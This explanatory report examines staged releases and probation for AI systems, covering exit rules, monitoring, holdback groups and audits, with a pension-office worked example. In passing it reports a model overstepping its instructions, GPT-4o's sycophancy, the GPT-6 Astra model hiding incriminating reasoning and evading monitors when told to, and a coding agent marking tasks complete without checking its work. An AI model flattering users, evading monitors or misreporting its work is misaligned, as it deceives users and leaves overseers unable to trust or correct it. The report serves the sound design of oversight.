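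The decision to widen access is the hardest part of a staged release to assess. OpenAI promised wider access to GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks", and Google promised it for Carbon "as soon as possible". Neither phrase makes the release depend on a result. On the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would keep testing the model for two more weeks before launch, and the preview lasted almost exactly that long.

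That looks like a stage that ends on a set date whatever the results, but OpenAI may have been ready to stop if testers had found something serious. When the results are good, a stage that depends on them ends the same way as one that doesn't. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if the laboratory had published an exit rule in advance, or if a bad result had at some point delayed a release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that it overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor. That may have been sensible, since the model rarely did this and was better in other ways. But OpenAI hadn't stated a limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the behavior would have had to be for it to delay the release.

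Competition discourages labs from waiting. Google released Carbon only two weeks after Argon, and rivals may overtake a lab that holds a model back for three months. A limit written down before the results arrive would be harder to relax under that pressure than a general promise to be careful.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one release decision in much more detail, because it went wrong. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, A/B test results were good, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

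In a sense, OpenAI based its decision to launch on the test record. But the record measured whether users approved of the model, not whether it flattered them, so adding users to the A/B test would only have made the case for launching look stronger.

The testers' doubts were harder to use, because a feeling that something is off can't be compared with a threshold. A company that stopped for every such remark would also release very little. But launching was riskier here than holding the update back for two weeks to find out what bothered the testers, because it exposed all of OpenAI's users to a fault that the company could have looked for.

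An exit rule can allow for this by letting an experienced tester's doubts stop a release even when the numbers are good, but it should still require good numbers however enthusiastic testers are. OpenAI has since planned to involve volunteers before some launches, which will give it more opinions, but somebody still needs the authority to act on them.

### Staged use inside the labs

Labs also use new models internally before releasing them, a practice that comes closer to probation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most developed example. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's cybersecurity risk scale, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for such a model even when only its own staff use it.

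Astra first had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, and OpenAI could block its use if it failed. OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period before letting staff use it more widely as a coding agent. Software monitored all the work in which the model used tools and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI paused any noncompliant work until it complied with the safeguards. The company then based part of its monitoring for customers on what it had learned.

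This arrangement limited exposure, produced evidence from real work and let people intervene. The card's section on internal use doesn't include how long the restricted period lasted or the condition for ending it, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the period was. Much can go unnoticed in a short period, as it did in Anthropic's 24-hour review of an earlier Mythos model.

OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. Both models faced the same kind of work, so neither had easier tasks.

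But misconduct may not have fallen as much as the number of flags. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. Suppose that Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80, while Astra misbehaves in 60 and the monitor catches 40. Flags would fall by half, but misconduct by only 40%. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide, so the effect in ordinary work may be much smaller. Google's 80% fall in alerts may also overstate the fall in misconduct.

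Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The company's staff are also unusual users, because they know the product well, work mostly on software and research, and can ask the people who built the model when something looks odd. Their experience is good evidence about coding agents, but not about how the model will advise somebody on a pension.

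### The dispute over limited access

Supporters of limited access argue that it gives defenders time. According to KIberblick, the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon to find a set of flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, on 19 August. The public got Argon on 13 October, so defenders had almost eight weeks to work on repairs before attackers could use the same model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page makes the same argument for giving governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access.

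The US government had a related reason for the GPT-5.6 preview. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to a report cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

Thirteen days is a much shorter head start than eight weeks. A model may find a flaw in two hours, but somebody then has to write and test a repair, and thousands of organisations have to install it. When Google opened Carbon to the public, it was still withholding details of the two critical bugs until the disclosure process was complete. The public version has safeguards that make such attacks harder, so attackers didn't get everything the defenders had when the restricted stage ended. Still, if the aim is to get flaws repaired before the public release,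 the length of the restricted stage should depend on how many repairs people have installed.

When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it wrote that the government-approved access process it was following shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and defenders who need them. The objection is strongest for small defenders. A large bank may be on the approved list, but a town council or local clinic probably isn't, so it gets the model on the same day as would-be attackers.

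OpenAI also has a commercial interest in releasing its models quickly, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. It accepted the preview as a short-term step towards a repeatable process with known rules, but objected to case-by-case approval, which could last for any length of time. TechSpot found it unclear what criteria the government had set for customers.

Selected partners also gain a commercial advantage. A software company with early access can repair its products before its rivals can examine theirs, and a security vendor can sell a service that its competitors can't match. Others benefit too, since a safer operating system protects everyone who uses it. But a vendor left off the list may lose customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Open criteria would reduce this problem. Fairwind, which has more than 650 partners, at least has an application form, whereas a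 company that the government leaves off a private list may not know how to get on it.

Partners who depend on a laboratory for early access to its next model may also be less willing to report faults publicly. The laboratory could reduce this reluctance by promising in writing that criticism will not affect access.

The selection of early users also affects what the laboratory can learn. Security teams will use a model mostly for security work, so a month of their results may contain few medical questions, school essays or letters to pensioners. Adding more security teams would produce more evidence about the same tasks.

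A lab could deal with this by running two stages side by side. Vetted defenders would get the less restricted model to look for flaws. A small random sample of ordinary users would get the public version, with all its safeguards, and the lab would compare their results with those of similar users who still had the old model. The ordinary users would have to wait until the safeguards had passed their own tests, because a random sample of the public will include some people who want to misuse the model.

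## When the separation can end

None of the 2026 staged releases came with a published rule for ending probation. Writing one is difficult, partly because "ending probation" can mean three independent decisions. The pension office can send the system more letters, stop reading its drafts before they go out, or stop counting its errors separately from the clerks'.

### More letters, less review or one record

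Suppose 8% of the system's drafts are wrong, a clerk who reads them catches three-quarters of the errors, and clerks get 2% of their own letters wrong. Reading a draft takes five minutes.

| Letters the system answers each week | Drafts a clerk reads | Wrong letters from the whole office | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 20 | 4 hours |
| 50 | None | 23 | None |
| 1,000 | All | 20 | 83 hours |
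| 1,000 | None | 80 | None |

In this example, lifting the exposure limit adds no errors as long as clerks read the thousandth draft as carefully as the fiftieth. If they catch only half the errors, the office sends 40 wrong letters instead of 20. A fault that clerks can't recognise also reaches 20 times as many people. In return, the system takes over writing 950 letters a week.

Dropping prior review at 50 letters adds three wrong letters a week. The office already knows that 8% of drafts are wrong, but at this stage it learns whether that figure holds when nobody corrects the system, and how much trouble the wrong letters cause. With an 8% error rate, the office should never reach the last row. Even a system with a much lower error rate should spend some weeks in the second row before moving to the last. If the office lifts both restrictions in the same week and complaints rise, it won't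 know which change caused the increase.

Some decisions should always need a person's approval, because serious failures may be so rare that even a long clean record can't rule them out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a permanent "approval floor" for actions that are irreversible or affect a great deal at once.

Merging the records saves staff time and removes an AI label that can slow down work just as good as human work. Once the system answers nearly every letter, there are also few human results to compare it with. But if the office discovers in December that the version it used in March misread one form, a separate record lets it find every letter that version wrote. Without that record, the office has to reread the whole month's post or wait for complaints. It also no longer knows the system's error rate, so it can't tell whether to restrict it.

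The office can stop having clerks answer the same letters twice, which is the expensive part of the probation. The separate record should outlast the other two restrictions, because storing each letter's author and version where readers don't see them costs very little.

### Four kinds of exit rule

| Rule | Example | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Restrictions end after 12 weeks | Give the system very little work until the date arrives |
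| Volume | Restrictions end after 600 letters | Choose short, simple letters |
| Threshold | Restrictions end when no more than 2% of drafts are wrong | Stop recording borderline errors, or pick the best month |
| Human decision | Restrictions end when the manager signs | Sign because the budget already includes the savings |

Leaving the decision to a manager can also make probation last too long, because a manager who will be blamed for any later mistake has a reason never to approve ending it.

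Thresholds depend on what people count, even though they look the most objective. Jarmak discusses a proposal to give an agent more freedom once reviewers approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and notes that the practitioner who suggested it reported no measurement to support that figure. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions. Reviewers approve 76 unchanged, correct and then approve four, and reject or never answer the other 20. The unchanged approval rate is 76%, but it becomes 95% if somebody leaves out the last 20. Counting corrected actions as approvals can also hide errors. If a reviewer approves every database query only after correcting its date range, the approval rate is 100%, even though the system would get every query wrong by itself.

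Combining the rules makes each trick harder. The US government combines two of them for federal employees with irregular hours. Those on a one-year probation must complete 260 paid days and can't finish in less than a calendar year. The pension office could similarly require 12 weeks, 600 randomly chosen letters, an acceptable error rate and a sign-off that can't override bad figures.

### When nobody decides

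An exit rule also needs a default for when the period ends and nobody has acted. In April 2025, President Trump reversed the default for new federal employees, who had until then become permanent unless their agency removed them. *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (Federal Register, 2025) ends their employment on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies, within the final 30 days, that keeping them advances the public interest. According to official guidance in FEDweek, an employee does not become permanent because the agency forgot to send a dismissal notice. If an administrative error prevented certification, the agency head has 30 days to ask for the employee's reinstatement.

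Government auditors had found that agencies were keeping poor performers through inaction, and the order addresses that problem. But it doesn't make the decision depend on the employee's record, because agency heads may also consider the agency's needs and goals, at their "sole and exclusive discretion". Under the new default, a good employee can lose a job because nobody completed a form, and a hurried manager can still certify 40 people in an afternoon.

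Software has no livelihood to lose, so the fairness objection mostly doesn't apply to an AI system, though pensioners could still lose a better service. A sensible default for the office is to keep the restrictions in place after week 12 and withdraw the system if nobody has made a decision by week 16. That way, the restrictions aren't lifted just because nobody acted, and the trial can't continue indefinitely. The office could also copy the order's instruction to meet each employee at least 60 days before the end of probation where practicable, since a review on the last day leaves no time to fill gaps in the evidence.

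Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets developers test high-risk AI systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, but sets a maximum length for these tests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, with an extension of another six months if the developer gives notice first.

The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex leaves that time limit unchanged but changes which systems developers may test. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows, these now include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, as well as systems for the sensitive uses on the Act's own list. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft, under the same time limit.

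A maximum length stops a company from calling a permanent launch a test, but it doesn't ensure enough evidence. For example, six months at 50 letters a week gives only 1,300 letters. After reaching the limit, the system must still meet the Act's ordinary requirements before it goes on the market.

### A graduation rule with numbers

*The Digital Apprentice* contains a more complete exit rule. Weber and Taneja divide an agent's work on one skill into windows of equal size that don't overlap. If people correct c of the N outputs in window t, the correction rate is

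ρₜ = c/N

The agent moves up a level only if all these conditions hold:

- ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃, so the rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρₜ is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, if the organisation has a validated way of scoring them.
- A named person authorises the promotion.

Weber and Taneja let each organisation set the limits. Suppose the pension office applies the rule to letters about changes of address, with 50 drafts in each window, a 4% limit for promotion and no quality score.

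| Window | Corrected drafts | Correction rate | Lower than three windows earlier? | At or below 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16% | – | No |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | – | No |
| 3 | 5 | 10% | – | No |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 2 | 4% | Yes | Yes |

After window five, the manager may promote the system for this type of letter only. If she does nothing, the system stays at its current level. Suppose she signs, and four windows later a new form leads to seven corrections in 50 drafts. That is 14%, above the office's 10% threshold for demotion, so the system moves down automatically. To move up again, it has to meet the conditions again and get another signature. Slow promotion and immediate demotion make sense when too much freedom does more damage than too little.

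Under the first condition, a system that needs no corrections in any window can never be promoted, because its count cannot fall below zero. A consistently good system has to wait until, by chance, a better window follows a worse one. The condition also gives suppliers a reason to start badly. The office could fix this by accepting either an improvement or several consecutive windows below the limit.

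With only 50 drafts per window, luck also strongly affects the result. A system whose true correction rate is 8%, twice the limit, has about a 19% chance of meeting both numerical conditions at any one check, and an 88% chance of passing at least one of the nine checks from window four to window 12. After promotion, it has about a 21% chance of triggering demotion in each window, so it would typically stay promoted for about five windows. Using 200 drafts per window would cut its chance of passing a given check to 2%, but at 50 letters a week the first check would come after 16 weeks.

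Demotion becomes harder to trigger at the highest level, where people intervene only in exceptional cases, because the recorded correction rate can fall to almost nothing when nobody is reading the drafts. Weber and Taneja also demote a system when its work looks too different from what it has handled before, which helps with unfamiliar letters but not with mistakes on ordinary ones. To catch those mistakes, the office has to calculate the correction rate from a random sample of drafts that somebody reads.

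### What counts as evidence

Weber and Taneja's rule depends on how carefully people correct the drafts. *Soei* relies on independent checks of the work instead and requires more at each level.

| The coding agent may | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Suggest code | None |
| Edit files, with a person's approval | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| Return finished work without approval at each step | A check behind every claim that work is complete, or a clear warning that there was none |
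| Work with other agents that build on its output | Checks behind at least 95% of completion claims, and a traceable history for every handover |
| Release software unattended | Results tested against known answers, a signed history of each product and automatic withdrawal of permission if results worsen |

*Soei* examined 45 working sessions between one developer and a coding agent. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing code, but in only 136 cases (42%) had it checked the work after the edit and before marking the task complete. An agent with this record falls far short of the 95% target. One developer's sessions can't show how common the problem is, but they show why an agent's own report that it has finished is poor evidence for promoting it.

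*Soei*'s measure has a different weakness, because the prototype detects that a check took place but not whether the work passed. An agent could run a test, see it fail, declare the task complete and still improve its score. *Soei* lists recording the results of checks among its first planned improvements.

The pension office could combine the two approaches. Its software could record whether the system looked up a pensioner's account before stating a payment date, and a clerk could judge whether the date was right. The lookup record would reveal guesses that a tired clerk had approved because they looked plausible. The clerk would catch cases where the system had opened the right account but misread it.

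### Which updates restart probation

Jarmak holds that a track record describes one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and that changing any of them reopens the question of whether probation can end. Applied strictly, this view would keep a frequently updated system on probation permanently.

The US Food and Drug Administration (2024) takes a less rigid approach to medical devices, which it describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A company applying to sell an AI device can include such a plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make, the method and pass marks it will use to test each one, and an assessment of the changes' risks and benefits. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method. Other significant changes generally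 need a fresh review.

The pension office could agree a similar plan with its supplier before probation begins:

| Change | Check | Effect on restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected telephone number in a template | Read a few affected letters | None |
| Reworded instructions | Run old letters through both versions and compare errors | None if the new version does no worse |
| New model | Run the old letters, then review new drafts before they go out | Return to 50 letters a week and restart the count |
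| New type of letter | Keep a separate record for that type | Start probation for that type only |
| Power to change payments | Have the system propose changes for a clerk to approve | Start probation for that power only |

The rules for federal employees follow similar logic. Earlier service counts towards a new probation period only if it was in the same agency and line of work, with no more than one break, of 30 days or less. An employee who becomes a supervisor for the first time serves a new probation period, because a good record as a clerk is limited evidence that someone can manage people.

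A change control plan works best when the developer can describe future changes precisely. A heart monitor manufacturer may know it will retrain the software on recordings from a new sensor. A language model supplier may not know how its next model will differ, so the pension office should treat anything the plan doesn't cover as a new model.

### What appears after a clean record

New medicines go through much stricter tests than most AI systems, and serious problems still appear after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the agency's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements.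 The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

These figures don't mean the agency was wrong to approve a third of the drugs. Companies withdrew only three of them for safety reasons, and patients could keep taking most of the others with better warnings. The results support ending trial restrictions while continuing to collect evidence.

Under Europe's black-triangle scheme, some medicines, including those with a new active substance, carry an inverted black triangle in their leaflets and a sentence explaining that they are under additional monitoring. The triangle normally stays for five years, or until regulators remove it. Doctors can prescribe the medicine as usual, but the symbol encourages them and their patients to report suspected side effects. An AI system could likewise keep a visible "new" label after the limits on its use end. The scheme's weakness is that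 it relies on someone noticing a problem and connecting it with the medicine.

AI health tools often have less follow-up. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-launch monitoring plans for only 9% of AI tools registered with the US regulator. The EU's AI Act requires such plans for high-risk systems, but the amendment on EUR-Lex gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and a template.

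Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system can have an excellent overall record and still have a specific fault. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

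Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have worsened its injury figures. Closed freeways make up a tiny share of driving, so a car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still fail to recognize that a police car blocking the road means it is closed.

The response was a demotion limited to the work where the fault had appeared. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Withdrawing them everywhere would have put passengers back into cars that crash more often, while leaving them on freeways because of their good average would have ignored direct evidence of a dangerous fault. Treating freeways and city streets separately made it possible to avoid both outcomes.

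### The costs of waiting and of hurrying

Keeping restrictions for too long also harms people. Suppose the pension system, working without review, gets 1% of letters wrong while clerks get 2% wrong. Every week that the office limits the system to 50 letters instead of 1,000, about ten more people receive a wrong letter. If the system instead gets 5% wrong, raising the limit to 1,000 adds about 29 wrong letters a week.

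If the two mistakes would last equally long, the office should widen the system's use once it thinks the chance of the 5% error rate is below one in four. But a bad promotion may last longer, because it continues until somebody notices the errors, whereas the office can end an unnecessary delay at its next meeting. Checks after promotion shorten that time, so an office with good checks can promote the system earlier.

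Prior review also catches fewer errors per hour as a system improves. If 8% of 1,000 drafts are wrong and clerks catch three-quarters of the errors, they spend about 83 minutes reading for each error they catch. If 0.5% are wrong, they spend 22 hours. The proportion of errors they catch will probably fall as well, because it is hard to stay alert through hundreds of correct drafts. The office would then be paying for a mostly nominal check, and the correction rate would fall because clerks were missing more errors, which would look like further improvement in the system.

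Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors in drafts to measure reviewers' attention. The office could add 20 such drafts to the clerks' work each month. If the clerks catch only ten, and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, a recorded correction rate of 4% suggests a true error rate of about 8%. Very obvious planted errors would make the clerks seem more attentive than they are. If a clerk misses a planted error, someone has to remove the draft before it reaches a pensioner.

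Jarmak suggests a different test for reviewers who approve actions such as database changes. Before approving an action, a reviewer would predict which records it will affect and explain how to undo it. A reviewer who can't do this provides little protection. Jarmak also warns against promoting a system when reviewers approve more of its work unchanged but have to reverse more of it later, because this suggests the reviewers have become less careful.

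Ending the separation too early does less visible harm. Once clerks stop answering letters, the office can no longer compare the system's work with theirs, and the clerks gradually lose practice. Managers may also stop asking about errors because the system is no longer a pilot. The quality of the letters can then decline slowly for months, particularly if recipients don't notice the errors.

### Holdback groups and random audits

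The office can get most of the system's benefit and still notice if it gets worse by reversing the original split. The system answers 950 letters a week and clerks answer a random 50, which form the holdback group. Each week, somebody checks those 50 and a random 50 of the system's letters without knowing who wrote which. At five minutes a letter, this takes about eight hours, a tenth of the time needed to check all 1,000.

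The sample of the system's letters shows whether its error rate has changed, and the sample of the clerks' letters helps show why. Suppose a new pension law comes into force and the system's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. If the clerks' error rate has also risen to 5%, the new law has probably made the letters harder, and returning all of them to clerks would achieve little. If the clerks' rate is still 2%, the problem is with the system.

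Auditing 50 of the system's letters a week is enough to detect a large decline in accuracy. Suppose the office investigates whenever the audit finds nine or more errors in those letters over four weeks. If the true error rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm in each four-week period is about 2%. If the rate has risen to 6%, the chance of an alarm after four weeks at the new rate is about 85%. By then, the system will have sent about 150 more wrong letters than it would have at 2%. The office will also need many months to detect a small difference between the two groups from the clerks' 50 letters a week.

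An average can hide a serious decline for a small group, as Dolin and colleagues point out for patients. If 5% of letters come from pensioners abroad, the office's four-week audit will contain only about ten of them. The office can deliberately sample more of these letters, but then has to adjust the overall figure. Jarmak gives the same advice about software that flags suspicious work. Suppose the software flags 100 of the system's 950 letters, and 20% of the flagged letters and 1% of the other 850 are wrong. If the office checks 25 from each group and pools the results without adjusting them, it can expect to find an error rate of about 10%, although the true rate is 3%.

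Dolin and colleagues propose separating two kinds of test. One looks for changes in the incoming cases and often needs no correct answers, so an organisation can run it often and with little effort. The other checks whether performance has fallen by more than an amount chosen in advance. For the pension office, a sudden rise in letters about divorce would be a reason to audit more of them that week, but not to demote the system unless the audit found more errors. Dolin and colleagues developed the approach for tools that make predictions, and judging a free-form letter is harder than checking whether a predicted illness occurred.

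Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explain why many organisations would struggle to do even this much. Their report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Organisations often have no reliable correct answers to compare with a system's output, and no baseline from before launch. They may not have decided how large a change should trigger action, or who should take it. Some effects appear only after long observation, and human review becomes expensive as use grows. User feedback is no substitute, because many users ignore surveys and those who reply tend to be unhappy.

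A probation period can prevent several of these problems. By week 12, the pension office has a set of checked answers, an error rate for its clerks, and staff who know how to judge a letter. It can set its alarm levels while that information is fresh. An office that skips probation has to gather all this later, when clerks may no longer be doing the work needed for a baseline.

A holdback group raises an ethical problem if the system is better than the clerks. If the system's error rate is 1% and the clerks' is 2%, keeping 50 letters a week with clerks produces about 26 avoidable wrong replies a year. The office can reduce this number by making the group smaller once the system has been stable for some time, or by recording the first clerk's answer and then having a second clerk check it before it goes out. Where an error could cause serious injury, it would be wrong to knowingly give some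 people the worse option, so the office would have to rely on audits, old cases and comparisons with other organisations instead.

The group also keeps a few clerks in practice, but people who answer 50 letters a week can't take over 1,000 the next morning. An office with so few clerks needs another way to respond to a serious fault, such as returning to an earlier version of the system or having staff from other departments read the current system's drafts.

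The pension office should test whatever arrangement it chooses before an emergency. Jarmak built an approval queue to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them, but an audit later found that some scripts bypassed the queue when a component was missing. The office could look for similar gaps by demoting its system for one ordinary day each quarter and checking that no draft goes out unread.
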